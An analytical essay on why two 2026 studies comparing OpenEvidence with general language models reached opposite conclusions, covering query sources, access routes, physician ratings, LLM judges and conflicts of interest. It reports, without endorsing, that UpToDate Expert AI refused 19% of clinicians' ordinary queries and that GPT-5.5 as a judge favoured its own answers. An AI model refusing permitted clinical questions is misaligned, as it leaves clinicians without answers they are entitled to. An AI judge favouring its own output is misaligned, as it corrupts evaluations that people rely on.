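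An evaluator can test a stated reason by removing it from the record, as in the hepatitis example. If the answer stays the same, either the reason played no part or the model had enough other evidence. The evaluator can then remove the other cited findings one at a time and in combination. To test a heat map, the evaluator can cover the highlighted region and compare the result with covering an equally large region elsewhere.

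## Why comparisons of clinical AI tools reach opposite conclusions

Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with leading general models. The general models came out ahead in one study and OpenEvidence in the other. Both studies included questions that clinicians had asked at work, and in both, physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. All the systems write prose, so the conflict can't be explained by differences in output format, which complicate comparisons with classifiers.

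### The two studies

The first study began as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 public test questions. Reviewers at *Nature Medicine* objected that no physician had rated the answers. The researchers then switched to newer models and added 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

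In the published version, the general models led on all three tests: 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench (OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria) and the 100 queries. Twelve physicians scored the answers to the queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians rated each answer, so the study's 1,800 ratings cover 600 answers to 100 queries.

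| System | Mean score, 100 NYU queries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview (search summaries) | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All the statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three.

Feng and colleagues used 620 queries that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. The 149 physicians who took part saw two answers side by side and chose, for each of five qualities, whether one was somewhat better, much better or about equal. The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons that a system won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence led on all five qualities, three of which appear here:

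| Win difference, percentage points | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

The studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | NYU Langone's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
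| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, by hand, most recently in February 2026 | Programming interface, version of 15 June 2026 |
| Access to general models | Programming interface, with web search | Programming interface, with web search |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to queries by specialty |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers |
| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied queries, sent surveys, paid respondents |

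### Questions, versions and access

In each study, the kind of system that did best was the one whose users had supplied the queries. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes a physician, Adam Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many clinicians do the same, a sample of queries from either tool will contain more of the questions that tool handles well.

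In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Eric Oermann, the first study's senior author, pointed to the length of the queries. He said NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, while the queries in the other study were far longer. However, Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 of their queries, and each is a single sentence or phrase of at most 30 words. Claude Opus 4.6 had reworded the queries to remove identifying details, which may have shortened some, but the systems and the physicians saw the reworded versions.

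The source of the queries can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also reached opposite results on HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues used language models to apply HealthBench's marking criteria and found the general models ahead. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led again, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. The studies used different samples of HealthBench questions as well as different graders.

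Newer general models don't explain the reversal either. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared in both studies, beating OpenEvidence in the first and losing to it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it had no public version number, so outsiders can't tell what changed. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company released three new models to clinicians in September, so both studies tested an older product.

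How researchers access a tool could also affect its results. Vishwanath and colleagues typed every question into the clinical tools' websites because they had no programming interface. A reviewer objected that a website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's programming interface, partly to avoid formatting and truncation problems when copying from the website. OpenEvidence's lowest score in the Vishwanath study was for clarity, at 2.84, and damaged formatting could have contributed. But if its overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall scores. Nobody has published a test of the same version of OpenEvidence through both routes.

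Refusals may also explain UpToDate Expert AI's low score, since it declined to answer 19% of the queries. If physicians gave each refusal the lowest mark on every quality, its remaining answers averaged about 3.68, level with the best general model. If the researchers left refusals out of the average, its answers averaged 3.17. Evaluators should report refusals and wrong answers separately because they have different consequences for a doctor.

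Answer length had a large effect in the second study:

| Win difference for accuracy | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may largely explain why it ranked last. OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain why it ranked first.

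### Preferences, scores and mistakes

Physicians' preferences between two answers don't measure how many mistakes each answer contains. Suppose both answers recommend the same wrong dose, but one has clearer headings. A physician may fairly call that one more useful, and the comparison will record a win but neither error. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time. The other 40.3% were ties, which could mean both answers were right or both were wrong.

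The strength of a physician's preference is only a rough measure of how serious the difference between two answers was. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better" or "much worse", OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points. About 15 points of its lead came from answers that physicians considered only somewhat more accurate. A rating of "much better" could mean that the other answer contained a dangerous error or several small ones, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

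The ratings of the five qualities may not have been independent. In the main analysis, physicians saw the text of each answer without its citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which gives a reader something to judge, but physicians may also have assumed that an answer they liked had better sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, directly checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence's answers and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported what the answers said, so they could have missed misapplied guidelines.

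MedQA has an answer key, so an exam score counts wrong answers, but a wrong letter doesn't show whether the model missed a finding, lacked a fact or misapplied a rule. Scores from 1 to 4 are slightly more informative because they rate correctness separately from clarity. Even so, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that holistic ratings would favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational.

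#### Harm and hallucination flags

The first study came closer to counting errors, because its physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained a hallucination. It found no significant difference between the six systems on either measure, but this finding may rest on very few errors. The researchers used Cochran's Q, which extends the McNemar test to more than two systems. For hallucinations, Q was 5.00, the value the formula gives if only one of the 600 answers was flagged. For harm, Q was 4.00, the value it gives for two harmful answers from different systems, to different queries. Other counts would also produce these values, so these counts are a possible reconstruction and not a published result. If the counts were this small, the test had no realistic chance of detecting a difference between the systems.

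The agreement figures suggest that individual physicians flagged many more answers. The researchers report agreement on these flags as PABAK, a version of kappa that equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. It was 0.95 for hallucination and 0.86 for harm, which means that pairs of raters agreed 97.5% and 93% of the time. When three raters split over an answer, two of the three pairs disagree, so the raters must have split over about 22 of the 600 answers for hallucination and about 63 for harm. If the test counted only answers that most raters flagged, it ignored those that only one rater flagged. Adjudicating the disputed answers would have been a good start to an error analysis.

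One reviewer asked for a structured list of error types. The researchers pointed to their scoring scale and to findings such as OpenEvidence's low clarity. The reviewer replied that this "was not really a failure mode analysis", which seems right.

#### NOHARM

A third group, the ARISE research network, counted potentially harmful errors directly. Palmer describes its test, NOHARM, which draws on more than 1,000 clinical questions from real consultations with specialists. The network rated the potential harm of the plausible responses to each case. Four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for the general models. The most common error was leaving out a critical recommendation.

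This is better evidence about safety than a preference is, and it favours the clinical tools. But the four companies chose to give the researchers access to their programming interfaces, and UpToDate Expert AI is not in the results. The clinical group may therefore consist mainly of tools whose makers expected them to do well.

### Agreement between physicians and LLM judges

The physicians in the second study agreed with each other only modestly, with kappa values all below 0.4. Their raw agreement was about 75%, but Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step on the five-point scale. Two people choosing at random would agree by that standard 52% of the time.

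Physicians in the first study also agreed little on individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa) of 0.10 to 0.20. Yet all 12 gave the general models higher average scores than the clinical tools. Each physician rated about 25 answers from each system, so much of the disagreement over single answers averages out, and the ranking can be fairly reliable even though the individual ratings are not. Averaging doesn't help error analysis, which has to establish what went wrong in a particular answer.

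Language models made poor substitutes for the physicians. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. They then compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems form six pairs, so across the five qualities there are 30 pairs to put in order. The published averages imply these counts:

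| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Tossing a coin for each pair would match about 15. GPT-5.5 matched fewer, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, where the physicians ranked it last. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. The judges gave more extreme win differences than the physicians did, so GPT-5.5's strong preferences may have outweighed those of the other judges.

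The paper says that the judges generally agreed with physicians about the best system, but GPT-5.5 can't have agreed on every quality. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five, so a judge that did the same would match them on at least 15 pairs, however it ranked the other systems, and GPT-5.5 matched fewer. Some mismatches matter little, though, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy.

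These results matter for the first study because the three general models it tested also served as its HealthBench judges. The researchers used a majority vote to limit any one judge's bias and acknowledged that some bias could remain. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that language models "tend to reward family resemblance". The second study's evidence for this is mixed, since GPT-5.5 preferred its own answers but the general models still tended to rate OpenEvidence highly. Judges may also behave differently when they apply fixed criteria than when they choose between two answers.

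HealthBench is also limited as a test of tools for doctors because most of its queries were not attributed to health professionals. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 20,034 queries from six public benchmarks, including 5,000 from HealthBench. They attributed only 1,327 to health professionals, which would be at most 27% of the HealthBench queries. Only 5.2% of the consumer queries contained laboratory results. A published comment that Zhao and colleagues cite questioned the first study's conclusion more broadly because its benchmarks were limited in scope. The 100 clinician queries partly address that objection, but they came from one institution.

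### Whether retrieval made the answers worse

Retrieval is a plausible cause of the clinical tools' poor results. Oermann told Palmer that tools using it can fetch the wrong references, and questioned whether it improves answers as their makers claim. A bad passage could mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it. Google AI Overview, which also summarises search results, scored about the same as the clinical tools in the first study. That is consistent with retrieval being the cause, but the score could also be due to the shortness of its summaries or possibly a weaker underlying model.

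Neither study tested the effect of retrieval, because both gave the general models web search, so all the systems could look things up. The first study's researchers say they can't definitively explain why the clinical tools did worse, because the companies don't disclose how the products work. The second study can't show that retrieval helped OpenEvidence either. Testing this would require running the same model on the same queries with and without the retrieved passages.

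### The dispute over conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence responded to the first study by demanding a retraction and a public apology. It also accused the researchers of bias, according to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*. Spichak reports that the company claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that his team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests under the institution's and the journal's rules. The researchers submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, six months before publication, but that date alone doesn't settle the allegation.

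The company also objected that general models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench answers during training. Two of the journal's reviewers had raised the same concern, and the researchers accepted that they could not rule it out. The concern doesn't apply to the 100 NYU queries, which were never public. OpenEvidence criticised the lack of detail about how the researchers chose those queries, while UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it. Both complaints are partly justified, because the researchers released only sample queries and the scoring scale. OpenEvidence's objection to MedQA is less convincing since September, when, as Bruce reports, the company announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on the test.

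OpenEvidence was much more involved in the second study. Three days after the first paper came out, the company approached Feng's team about a new comparison. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the queries, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed the survey. None of the authors work for the company, and Feng did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which. Blinding the analysis prevents some kinds of bias but can't correct for a pool of questions or physicians that favours one product.

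Only 1.2% of the physicians who received the email completed the survey. Slightly over half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account and may have recognised or grown used to its style. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity may have increased its lead but probably didn't create it. This comparison can't detect a bias that both groups shared, such as a greater willingness to answer a survey from a company they liked.

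A conflict of interest is a reason to check the choices that could have affected the result. This is easier for the second study because Feng and colleagues released every question, answer and rating. Other researchers could have specialists look for hallucinated findings, omissions and guideline errors in those answers, which would turn a preference study into an error analysis. The first study had less company involvement, but outsiders can check less of it.

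### Whole products and the effect of specialisation

Both teams also offer explanations that their designs can't test. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that scale and broad reasoning ability may matter more than medical tuning for some tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that targeted engineering can produce meaningful gains. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 may differ in their underlying model, sources, instructions, answer format and date of last update, and a win for either one would reflect the combined effect of any such differences.

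Other product comparisons have the same problem. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several centres, found that physicians rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device. This can help a breast clinic choose between those versions, but it doesn't show that specialisation made the other two worse. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own results. Most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. In Med Evidence Bench, the ranking of the two medical tools depended on the type of case, so a single verdict on medical tools would also be too broad.

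A product may also perform differently from one run to the next. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested Doctorina, which coordinates several language models during a consultation, on 150 simulated Polish patients. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina. In one run, its treatment plans scored 2.9 points below those of Claude Opus 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, the gap was 8.3 points and statistically significant. Part of the change came from technical failures, which were scored as zero. Those failures matter to a user of the product but are not evidence of how much medical ability its underlying models have.

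Isolating the effect of specialisation requires comparing two systems that differ in little else. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* comes closer by comparing MedGemma with general Gemma 3 models of the same size. MedGemma did only slightly worse than these models on general, non-medical tests, so its medical training seems to have reduced its general ability very little. For a similar test of OpenEvidence, its developers would need to run the underlying model with and without the medical training and retrieval, then give both sets of answers to independent raters.
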